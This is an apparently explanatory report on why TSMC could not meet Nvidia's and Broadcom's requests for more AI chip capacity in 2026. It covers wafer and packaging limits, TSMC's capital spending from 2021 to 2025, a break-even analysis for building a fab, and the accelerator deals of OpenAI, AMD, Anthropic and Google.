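# Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more TSMC capacity in January 2026

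## How AI chips are designed, made and ordered

On January 14, 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Nvidia and Broadcom had asked Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for more capacity to make AI chips. TSMC told both companies it could not give them as much as they wanted, according to two people with direct knowledge of the discussions.

TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Its factories, or fabs, process wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across that each yield many chips. The chips at issue in January were AI accelerators, processors for training and running AI models. TSMC makes both Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most widely sold accelerators, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are among their main rivals. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis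 for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists only Intel and Samsung as TSMC's competitors in advanced chips and describes both as behind it in technology.

### The companies involved

Nvidia designs GPUs but owns no chip factories. It gives TSMC a finished design, buys the chips TSMC makes from it, and sells them mostly as parts of complete server systems. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that data-center revenue, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for the rest, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing.

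Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company, and Broadcom places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. TSMC therefore learns of Google's plans largely through Broadcom's requests. Google uses TPUs in its own data centers and also supplies them to outside users, including the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips too. In November 2025 Nvidia announced that Anthropic would start with Nvidia systems that draw one gigawatt of electrical power. Growth at a single AI developer can thus increase both Nvidia's orders and Broadcom's.

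TSMC calls the cloud companies its customers' customers, which is a little too simple because several of them also design accelerators. Amazon, for example, buys Nvidia GPUs in very large numbers but also has its own chip, Trainium, which competes with those GPUs for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

### From design to server

An accelerator is designed for one particular node, or generation of manufacturing process. TSMC calls its recent nodes N7, N5, N3 and N2, for 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometers, although the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and runs them on less power. Nodes also have variants. N3E and N3P are later versions of N3, and the 4NP process that Nvidia has used belongs to the N5 family. TSMC defines 7-nanometer and newer processes as "advanced", and they brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025,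 according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of its January 15 call.

Engineers cannot carry a design unchanged from one node to another, let alone from one foundry to another. They have to lay out the circuits to the rules of the new process, make test chips and correct any faults. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the January call that a customer needs two to three years to prepare a product that makes full use of an advanced technology, then another one to two years after the product is approved to ramp up to full production. Wei was answering a question about customers leaving for Intel, so he had no reason to understate the difficulty. He repeated a customer's remark that choosing a technology is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" when he returned to the subject in July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor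 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Production begins when a blank wafer enters the fab. Machines coat it with thin films, print circuit patterns on it with light and etch away the unwanted material, repeating this cycle layer by layer through hundreds of steps. TSMC did not say on its January or July call how long a wafer spends in the fab or how long packaging takes afterwards. Chiam and colleagues wrote that Amazon's Trainium3 would enter wafer production from early 2026 to support a large rise in output in the second half of the year. That suggests a delay of some months, which includes packaging and the gradual build-up of production as well as the processing of any one wafer.

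After electrical tests, a saw cuts the wafer into separate rectangles of silicon, called dies. The larger the dies, the fewer accelerators can be made from each wafer. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimeters. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for at most 82 such dies, and fewer in practice because some silicon is lost at the round edge and some dies are faulty. The main dies in leading accelerators are close to this maximum size, and each Blackwell GPU, Nvidia's main product in 2025, contains two of them. Phone processors are much smaller, so one wafer yields several hundred.

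Packaging then joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's main method for AI accelerators is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin, densely wired base, which lets data move between them quickly. It mounts this assembly on a substrate that connects to a circuit board. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in their own fabs, but TSMC contributes to some of it. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), from April, lists HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of the stacks, among the products that use N3.

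TSMC controls all of the wafer stage but only part of the packaging stage. ASE and Amkor, which specialize in packaging, have also done CoWoS work. Nvidia, for example, used Amkor to package H200 GPUs bound for China. Intel sells an alternative method called EMIB. Chiam and colleagues say Amazon and Google are adopting it to different degrees.

In the final stage, other manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into racks with power supplies, cooling and network links. One such rack, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. By November 2026 it was shipping at Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and two smaller providers, CoreWeave and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer.

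### Why capacity changes slowly

Foundries count capacity in wafers per month, either for one fab or for all the fabs on a node. In January, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that a thousand wafers per month of N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3. The die count above gives a rough upper limit on accelerator output. Ten thousand wafers a month could yield at most 820,000 dies of the largest size, or 410,000 GPUs with two such dies each, before any losses.

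In the short run this capacity is close to fixed. Chipmaking machines have to stand in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, so a fab without spare cleanroom space cannot add more of them. Chiam and colleagues gave this as the reason TSMC could not simply start more N3 wafers in 2026, and expected supply to stay below demand for the following two years. TSMC can increase the output of its existing lines to a limited extent by raising productivity and refitting N5 equipment for N3. Wei mentioned an improvement of 1% or 2% from using AI in TSMC's fabs.

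Wei said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and in April that ramping it up takes another one to two years. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, the building was complete by January 2026, but TSMC planned to install the machines during 2026 and didn't expect volume production until the second half of 2027, even after bringing the schedule forward.

Extra money does little to shorten the wait. In January TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, but Wei said that this would contribute almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, because the spending was for supply in 2028 and 2029. By July he put the time from developing a technology and a product to high-volume production at more than five years, and at five to seven years for A14, the node that follows N2. These figures are easier to trust than the ones about switching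 foundries, because Wei gave several of them to analysts who wanted to know when supply would catch up, and TSMC's customers would not welcome a long wait.

Packaging capacity is a separate limit because it depends on different equipment, so TSMC can have more finished dies than its CoWoS lines can package, or too few to keep those lines busy. TSMC allocated about 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget to advanced processes and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items, though Wei said in July that the company moves money to whichever stage is the bottleneck.

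It is not entirely clear whether wafers or packaging was the tighter constraint in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues called wafers the dominant constraint and CoWoS packaging "tight but easing", and pointed out that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for dies it could not make. But in July, TSMC's Wei said that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed competing methods such as Intel's, because a die that Intel packages can still come from a TSMC wafer. Wei's statement is later and first-hand. Packaging had either tightened again by July or eased less than the analysts thought.

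Memory also limits accelerator production, and TSMC cannot relieve that shortage. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio approaches four with HBM4, which accelerators began to use in 2026. By July, Wei was also reporting a shortage of chip-testing machines. More N3 wafers would therefore have led to more accelerators only if packaging, memory and testing capacity had grown too.

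### The move to N3

For most of 2025, the best-selling accelerators and the newest phone processors were made on different nodes. Nvidia made Blackwell on 4NP, in the N5 family. N3, which had shipped commercially since 2023, was used mainly for phones and personal computers: Apple's iPhone and Mac processors, phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and some of Intel's PC processors. Google and AMD had already begun to use N3 for accelerators, and Nvidia and Amazon joined them in 2026. The table follows Chiam and colleagues.

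| Designer | Accelerator | TSMC process | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell | 4NP (N5 family) | Main product in 2025; forecast to outsell Rubin in 2026 |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3P | Production ramp in 2026 |
| Google | TPU v7 | N3E | In production during 2025; much higher volume in 2026 |
| Google | TPU v8 | N3 family | Transition begins in 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3P | First wafers in early 2026, large output in the second half |
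| AMD | MI350X | N3 family | Already on N3 before 2026 |
| AMD | MI400 | N2 for compute dies, N3 for others | Successor to the MI350 series |

Rubin needs N3 for more than the GPU. The Vera processor beside it in the rack uses N3P, and the chips that link the GPUs also use N3. New network switches from Nvidia and Broadcom are made on N3 too.

The timing mattered because TSMC must refit an N5 line before it can make N3 chips. When Nvidia moved its newest GPU to N3, it began competing with Google, Amazon, AMD and the phone makers for the same wafers. In late 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 12 New Advanced Process and Packaging Fabs in Taiwan*, drawing on the Taiwanese press, had already listed Rubin, Trainium3 and a version of Google's TPU v7 as contenders for 3-nanometer capacity in 2026. Chiam and colleagues called the result a "huge demand shock" and expected AI chips of all kinds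 to take just under 60% of N3 output that year.

N3 capacity was slow to adjust because TSMC historically adds no capacity to a node once it has reached its target, as the company told investors in April. TSMC had decided to depart from that practice and build more N3 fabs, but those would start volume production only between 2027 and 2028.

The move from N5-class to N3 production was gradual, and N5-class production remained important. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 28% in the last quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while N5's share fell from 35% to 28%. The later figures come from *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Vera Rubin systems brought Nvidia $20 billion in their first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That is a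 little under a fifth of the quarter's data-center revenue, which fits the forecast that Blackwell would remain the larger product in 2026.

### How customers reserve capacity

TSMC now starts working with its customers at least two to three years before production, and Wei said in July that the company has a good idea of their product roadmaps and production plans over several years. So TSMC knew well in advance which nodes its customers would use, but volume is much harder to predict.

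TSMC estimates demand by adding up what its customers say they will need and by making its own assessment of how large the market will be. It also talks to the cloud companies, which by January 2026 were asking TSMC directly for capacity even though they buy most of their chips through Nvidia, Broadcom and others.

TSMC does not build everything that customers ask for. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He attributed this to ambition, since a chief executive is supposed to be aggressive. Double counting could have the same effect. If a cloud company has not decided whether to fill a building with GPUs or TPUs, Nvidia and Broadcom may each include that building in their forecasts. TSMC therefore checks how far data centers have progressed, where they are and whether racks are available, so that its chips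 do not end up in storage. It has reason to be careful because it pays for any fab that stands idle, while much of the harm from building too little falls on customers who cannot get chips.

Price alone does not determine who gets TSMC's wafers. On the January call, Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because of the shift to newer, more expensive nodes. Huang replied that the benefit from pricing had only just covered TSMC's cost inflation. In July, Wei ruled out sudden price increases of four or five times, saying customers could not survive them. If a company charges less than buyers would pay in a shortage, it has to divide its output in some other way, which is why customers go to TSMC to ask for capacity. TSMC said in April that it does not "play favorites" among them.

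The terms on which customers reserve wafers are mostly private, but Nvidia's accounts show some of what it has prepaid and committed to buy. *Primary documents*, an unsigned online compilation that cites Nvidia's quarterly filing for October 2025, says the company then had $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements. Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings* puts Nvidia's commitments to future purchases of supply and capacity at $279 billion on July 26, 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, and secwatch.observer gives $390 billion for the following quarter.

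Nvidia can take on such commitments partly because its customers plan years ahead. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another two million GPUs by about mid-2028. Nvidia's commitments cannot be read as a reservation at TSMC, because they also cover memory and data-center infrastructure, and the totals do not show how much of the money is for TSMC's wafers or packaging.

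## Why TSMC had too little capacity by 2025

Most of the capacity TSMC could offer Nvidia and Broadcom in January 2026 came from investments it had made in 2024 or earlier. Its capital spending peaked in 2022, dropped in 2023 just as the AI boom began, and did not recover until 2025.

### Capital spending from 2021 to 2025

TSMC raised its capital spending to $30 billion in 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, according to TSMC's *2021 Business Overview*. For 2022 it budgeted $40 billion to $44 billion. In June 2022, its then chairman, Mark Liu, told shareholders the company was entering "a structural and high-growth phase", Taipei Times (2022) reported. Demand then weakened, and TSMC spent only about $36 billion that year.

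The table's dollar figures for 2022 and 2023 follow from the totals TSMC gave in January 2026, which were $167 billion over five years and $101 billion over the last three of those years. The Taiwan-dollar spending figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Financial Modeling Prep, a data site, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*. Revenue figures up to 2024 come from AlphaPilot's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*, a compilation of company accounts.

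| Year | Capital spending (US$ billion) | Capital spending (NT$ trillion) | Revenue (NT$ trillion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 54% |
| 2022 | about 36 | 1.09 | 2.26 | 48% |
| 2023 | about 30 | 0.95 | 2.16 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 0.96 | 2.89 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 34% |

TSMC's capital spending in US dollars fell in both 2023 and 2024, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2024 decline was due to exchange rates. In Taiwan dollars, spending rose slightly that year, while revenue grew by a third.

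TSMC cut its capital spending after a slump in demand that had little to do with AI. Consumers and companies that had bought new phones, computers and servers during the pandemic did not need more, and the number of wafers TSMC started collapsed in the fall of 2022, according to The Next Platform's *TSMC Is Running Ahead Of Forecasts On AI Growth*. In July 2023, TSMC said it expected its dollar revenue to fall by about 10% that year and was tightening its capital spending (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). Spending then declined relative to revenue over the following several years, as Huang, the finance chief, had expected.

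In the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), held in October, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan said that TSMC's revenue had grown 50% from its 2022 peak, while its capital spending had grown only about 10%. The gap is wider in the full-year figures in Taiwan dollars, which show revenue up about two-thirds and spending up about a fifth. Huang replied that "if we do our job right," revenue should grow faster than capital spending. He added that a company of TSMC's size was unlikely to raise its spending sharply in any one year, though three months later TSMC set a 2026 budget about a third higher than its 2025 spending.

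Revenue is an imperfect measure of how fully TSMC's fabs were used. The Next Platform calculated that TSMC's revenue per wafer in the third quarter of 2025 was 59% higher than three years earlier, enough to account for all the growth that Hariharan cited. TSMC's output did not pass four million wafers a quarter until that same quarter. TSMC was therefore selling much more expensive wafers, but not many more of them. However, the wafer total covers every node, and Nvidia can't use spare capacity for older chips. Revenue grew most in the newest nodes, rising by more than 60% in a year for both N5 and N3, compared with 16% for N7.

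### What TSMC expected from AI

TSMC noticed the AI boom in 2023 but expected much slower growth than occurred. On the July 2023 earnings call, C.C. Wei said that processors for AI work in servers made up about 6% of revenue. TSMC forecast that these sales would grow by close to 50% a year for five years, to a low-teens percentage of revenue. Wei also said that AI demand was not enough to offset weakness everywhere else.

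Liu said TSMC had made its forecast by assuming that a certain share of data center processors would be AI processors and calculating demand from that. He said the company had yet to fit the model to real data and could not extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI to the long term. He also expected AI chips to displace ordinary server processors in the short term, because the cloud companies' budgets were fixed. If so, a boom in AI chips would not necessarily require many more wafers in total.

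The forecast was out of date within a year. By April 2024, TSMC expected AI processors to make up a low-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue (TrendForce, 2024), about four years earlier than forecast. In 2025, accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage. Fabs take so long to build that even a quick response in spring 2024 would have added little fab space before 2026.

By then, TSMC had heard a far more ambitious forecast from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Around the end of 2023, he visited its headquarters and told executives that his plans would take $7 trillion, many years and 36 new chip plants, along with more data centers. This account comes from two people briefed on the conversation, cited in *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), a New York Times report syndicated in the Oman Observer. One of them said the executives thought the plan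 was ridiculous and called Altman a "podcasting bro".

That nickname rests on a single unnamed source. TSMC's spokesperson said only that the company was open to discussions and concentrating on its existing expansion projects. OpenAI denied that it had ever considered projects worth trillions and said it was exploring hundreds of billions. Still, the scale makes the reported reaction easy to believe. According to the same article, a plant costs up to $43 billion, so 36 of them could cost about $1.5 trillion, or 50 years of TSMC's capital spending at the 2023 rate. But rejecting 36 plants was a different decision from rejecting two or three, and two or three more plants would have mattered a great deal by 2026.

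### The packaging shortage of 2023 and 2024

The first shortage of the AI boom was in packaging. In July 2023, Wei said TSMC had no problem supplying wafers for accelerators but had too little CoWoS packaging capacity to meet all its customers' needs. He planned to double that capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease toward the end of that year.

TSMC kept raising its plans for CoWoS capacity in 2024 but still expected to fall short of demand. In May, it planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026, according to Shilov's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (2024). That same month, TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Nvidia and AMD had already secured TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for 2024 and 2025. In July, Wei said supply would stay tight until 2025 and might ease in 2026, according to Longport's *TSMC Conference Call*, a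 summary of that month's earnings call. By October, TSMC intended to double CoWoS capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and still expected demand to exceed supply, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024).

Two doublings would quadruple CoWoS capacity from its 2023 level. TSMC could expand it this quickly partly because packaging is cheap compared with wafer production. Huang said in January 2026 that advanced packaging had historically taken about 10% or less of capital spending. Quadrupling N3 or N5 capacity would have required many new fabs.

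Each additional CoWoS line needs more processor dies, and at first TSMC had room to make them. It attributed a fall in its profit margin in the second quarter of 2023 mainly to its fabs being less busy. AI processors were then a small enough part of its business that their output could grow several times over on idle lines. By 2025 other markets were recovering, and the leading accelerators were about to move to N3 together. AI sales had also grown so much that doubling output again would take far more wafers than before. In October 2025 Wei described both wafer and packaging capacity as very tight, so TSMC now had a wafer shortage in addition to the existing packaging shortage.

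### How TSMC decides what to build

Teams from several TSMC departments estimate demand in two ways. The bottom-up estimate draws on more than 500 customers, and the top-down estimate starts with the size of a whole market. Liu's top-down estimate in 2023, for example, started with the share of data-center processors used for AI.

Wei said in October 2025 that AI was at such an early stage that accurate forecasting was very difficult. He said TSMC had previously relied on its direct customers and its own studies, but now also consulted the cloud companies that buy the finished systems.

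In January 2026 he described these conversations, which had taken up much of his time over the previous three or four months. He had asked the cloud companies what they were using AI for and whether it was helping their business, and said they had shown him evidence that it was. He had checked their finances and found them "very rich". When he asked about electricity, one company told him it had begun planning its supply five or six years earlier. TSMC also looked at the supply of turbines and cooling equipment.

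These checks help prevent double counting, but they are weaker evidence of demand several years ahead. A cloud company that wants more chips has reason to sound confident, and its wealth shows that it can pay for them in 2028 but not that it will want them. The conversations that Wei described also came too late to affect capacity in 2025.

TSMC's practice of not expanding a node past its target limited N3 capacity in particular, because new buildings went to the next node instead. The practice made sense when demand for a node faded early. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, said on the January call that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production, but now could still be rising in its fourth or fifth. Wei explained that customers now arrive in successive waves.

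Expanding a node's capacity late is risky if demand fades, because the equipment takes years to pay for. An analyst's question on TSMC's April 2026 call implied that the company writes off its equipment over about five years. Phone makers were the main early users of N3, and the wave of AI orders came in its fourth year. As late as October 2025, Wei said that TSMC planned to use new buildings for N2 and to get more N3 wafers by optimizing existing N5 and N3 capacity.

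### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson was more critical of TSMC. In *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in January 2026, he argued that the company had held back the AI industry for rational reasons.

He begins by saying that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending and that the depreciation on a fab stays the same whether or not anyone orders chips. The first claim is somewhat overstated. TSMC's depreciation in 2024 was NT$663 billion, according to Financial Modeling Prep, and AlphaPilot's figures imply that its cost of revenue was about NT$1,270 billion, so depreciation was equal to roughly half of production costs. But some of the remaining costs, such as engineers' salaries, are also hard to cut quickly, so a weaker version of his premise holds.

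Thompson infers from this that a foundry will build cautiously. If TSMC builds too much, it faces large losses and years of weak bargaining power over prices, while building too little means giving up some extra profit. He cites TSMC's flat spending after ChatGPT's release as evidence that it "didn't buy the AI hype" when other companies did. Chiam and colleagues likewise noted that TSMC's spending passed its previous peak only in 2025.

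Thompson argues that when TSMC declines to build, the risk passes to the cloud companies, which lose sales because they have too few chips. He quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all said in their latest results that demand exceeded their capacity. He thinks the losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, though they are easy to overlook because no cloud company will go bankrupt for lack of chips. He concludes that pleading with TSMC will not help, because it means asking the company to take the risk back, and that only competition from another foundry would change its behavior.

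Thompson explains TSMC's incentives well, but the spending record does not prove that those incentives caused the shortage. TSMC cut spending in 2023, a year after setting an optimistic budget, when its revenue was falling and its forecast for AI was one that turned out to be far too low. A company that was not trying to shift risk to its customers could have made the same mistake. The executives' remarks are also weak evidence about chips specifically, since Google's finance chief, for example, spoke about the pace of server deployment and data-center construction as well. Thompson relies on Wei to link the lost sales to TSMC, and Wei was repeating what a cloud company had told him.

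### The cost of an idle fab

When Hariharan asked in January whether AI was a bubble, Wei said he was "very nervous" about investing so much, and that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and TSMC writes it off over five years, or $4 billion a year. If depreciation is half of production costs, the fab costs another $4 billion a year to run. At a gross margin of 60%, about what TSMC earned in 2025, a fab running at full capacity would bring in $20 billion a year and leave a gross profit of $12 billion. These numbers are illustrative, but the proportions come from TSMC's accounts.

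TSMC loses at least the $4 billion of yearly depreciation (L) if it builds the fab and no orders come, and misses $12 billion of yearly profit (M) if it doesn't build and there would have been orders. Building is profitable on average when the probability of demand is greater than L / (L + M).

| Assumption | L (US$ billion) | M (US$ billion) | Probability of demand needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idle fab costs only its depreciation | 4 | 12 | 25% |
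| TSMC cannot save any running costs either | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Depreciation, plus a 5% price cut on all of TSMC's sales | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| The same, but TSMC recovers half of the missed profit later | 10 | 6 | 63% |

In the first case, TSMC should build even if it thinks the demand probably won't appear, so high fixed costs alone don't justify much caution when margins are this large. The last two rows give stronger reasons for caution. Spare capacity gives every customer a reason to ask for a discount, and a 5% discount on TSMC's 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion. And if customers have no other supplier, some will wait, so TSMC loses less when it has too little capacity. This is the best support for Thompson's view that a lack of competition makes the shortage worse.

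The example leaves out several things. A new fab earns less than the company average, which strengthens the case for caution. This is partly because TSMC has already written off the equipment in its older fabs. But TSMC can refit lines or offer them to other customers, so a fab is unlikely to stand completely idle. The last slump was also fairly mild. TSMC's gross margin fell from 59.6% in 2022 to 54.4% in 2023, and the company remained very profitable. It held $98 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, more than twice that year's capital spending. A collapse in AI demand would have been expensive but would not have threatened TSMC's survival.

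TSMC's customers probably lose more than TSMC does. The Next Platform estimated, as "rough math", that Nvidia earned about six times as much revenue from AI as TSMC did. At that ratio, a company like Nvidia would lose about $120 billion in sales from the $20 billion of wafers that TSMC does not make each year. TSMC counts only its own losses, so it can reasonably decide against building a fab that its customers very much want.

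## OpenAI's data centers and Google's chip orders in late 2025

In the four months before Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests became public, their customers announced plans for far more accelerators than TSMC could expect to make soon. OpenAI's plans were the largest. Between September 22 and October 13, 2025, it announced agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom totaling 26 gigawatts. Google's TPU orders drew less attention, but Google and its customers needed many of those chips sooner.

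AI companies state their plans in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can hold. One gigawatt can power as many as 750,000 US homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed to

| Supplier | Announced | Size | First deployment | Planned completion | Form of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | September 22, 2025 | At least 10 GW | Second half of 2026 | Not stated | Letter of intent |
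| AMD | October 6, 2025 | 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | Not stated | Purchase agreement, binding for the first gigawatt |
| Broadcom | October 13, 2025 | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 | End of 2029 | Term sheet for the racks |

The Nvidia plan was the least firm of the three. OpenAI (2025) announced it as a letter of intent, which records what two companies hope to agree on. The first gigawatt would use Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into service. The two companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

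AMD and OpenAI called their deal a "definitive agreement". OpenAI (2025) described it as covering several generations of AMD's GPUs, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 series. But according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a regulatory filing, OpenAI's binding purchase commitment covered only that first gigawatt.

To encourage OpenAI to buy the other five gigawatts, AMD gave it a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. AMD had 1.62 billion shares outstanding, according to ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI*, so the warrant covered about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the first shares when AMD has delivered the first gigawatt. It earns all of them only if purchases reach six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. Purchases by other companies on OpenAI's behalf also count. The warrant expires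 in October 2030.

Under the Broadcom plan, OpenAI would design its own chip. OpenAI (2025) said Broadcom would help develop the accelerators and deploy them in racks with Broadcom's networking equipment. The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but they had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet lists the main terms of a deal and usually doesn't oblige either side to complete it. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on Broadcom's chips. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported in September that OpenAI's chip would use TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

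OpenAI had publicly bound itself to buy one of the 26 gigawatts. But all three suppliers planned to start deliveries in the second half of 2026. Chips take months to make and package, so the suppliers needed wafers from TSMC in the first half of the year.

### What became of the three agreements

Fortune (2025) reported that on December 2, 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company still had no definitive agreement with OpenAI. Nvidia therefore had no final contract for the 10 gigawatts when it asked TSMC for more capacity.

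Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI was the first part of the deal to fail. At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026). Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" (Fortune, 2026). In February, the Financial Times reported that a $30 billion investment would replace the original plan (Reuters' *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal*, 2026). In March, Huang said a $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment*, 2026).

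OpenAI kept and expanded its plans to use Nvidia's chips. When it announced its new funding, OpenAI said it would use three gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference (running finished models) and two gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems for training. In August the two companies agreed on a larger project in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) said it had secured about 8 gigawatts there and that construction would continue through 2032. Bloomberg reported that the first 800 megawatts would come online by 2028.

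Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a blog post published on the day of the Ohio announcement, puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030. If Nvidia extends its support to the rest of the Ohio site, the total rises to about 16 gigawatts. That is more than the amount in the letter of intent, although the "planned" commitments may be no firmer than the letter.

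The first gigawatt was originally due in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia had little time left. In June, Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) forecast that Vera Rubin systems would reach OpenAI in the fall. Nvidia valued the equipment for 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio at $150 billion to $200 billion, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, the $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia sold in the quarter ending October 25 were enough for about half a gigawatt, and OpenAI was only one of the customers. Deliveries would have had to speed up sharply for OpenAI to receive its full gigawatt by the end of December.

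AMD was also close to its deadline. On November 3, 2026, its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company was deploying the MI455X, part of the MI450 series, and Helios, the rack built around it (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD planned to increase Helios production in the fourth quarter, when it expected total revenue of about $17 billion (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*, inews24). Even at half of Nvidia's price per gigawatt, one gigawatt of AMD's systems would cost more than $17 billion, so AMD probably could not deliver the whole first gigawatt to OpenAI in 2026. The first shipments may still have arrived on time.

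The Broadcom plan's progress is harder to judge. In December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts to expect the 10 gigawatts mostly in 2027, 2028 and 2029. If that schedule held, OpenAI's own chip accounted for little of TSMC's output in 2026. The chip could still have been part of Broadcom's request in January, since customers discuss capacity with TSMC years ahead.

### Google's TPUs and their outside buyers

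Google runs its search engine, its Gemini models and many other services on TPUs. In 2025 outside companies also began ordering enough of them to affect TSMC. Chiam and colleagues expected a "huge increase" in TPU shipments in 2026, which they attributed to Google's own needs and to demand from Anthropic and others. They also noted that forecasts of Google's 2026 capital spending had roughly doubled, a larger increase than for any other large cloud company.

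Anthropic placed the largest outside order for Google's chips. On October 23, 2025, the two companies announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, though the deal did not commit it to buying the full million. They valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. OpenAI's plans ran to 2029 and beyond, so Anthropic's much tighter schedule put more immediate pressure on TSMC.

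Anthropic placed some of its orders directly with Broadcom. In September 2025, Broadcom disclosed a $10 billion order for custom AI chips from an unnamed new customer, which some analysts guessed was OpenAI, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In December, Tan said the customer was Anthropic, which was buying complete racks of TPUs, and that it had ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026. These racks probably overlap with the million TPUs announced in October, so adding the two would count some chips twice.

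The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was in talks with Google and was considering spending billions of dollars to put Google's TPUs in its own data centers from 2027. Meta might also rent some from Google Cloud in 2026, but it had not yet ordered anything. Such a deal would not have required many TSMC wafers before late 2026, but the prospect gave Google a reason to ask for more capacity early, because it could not promise Meta chips for 2027 without wafers to make them.

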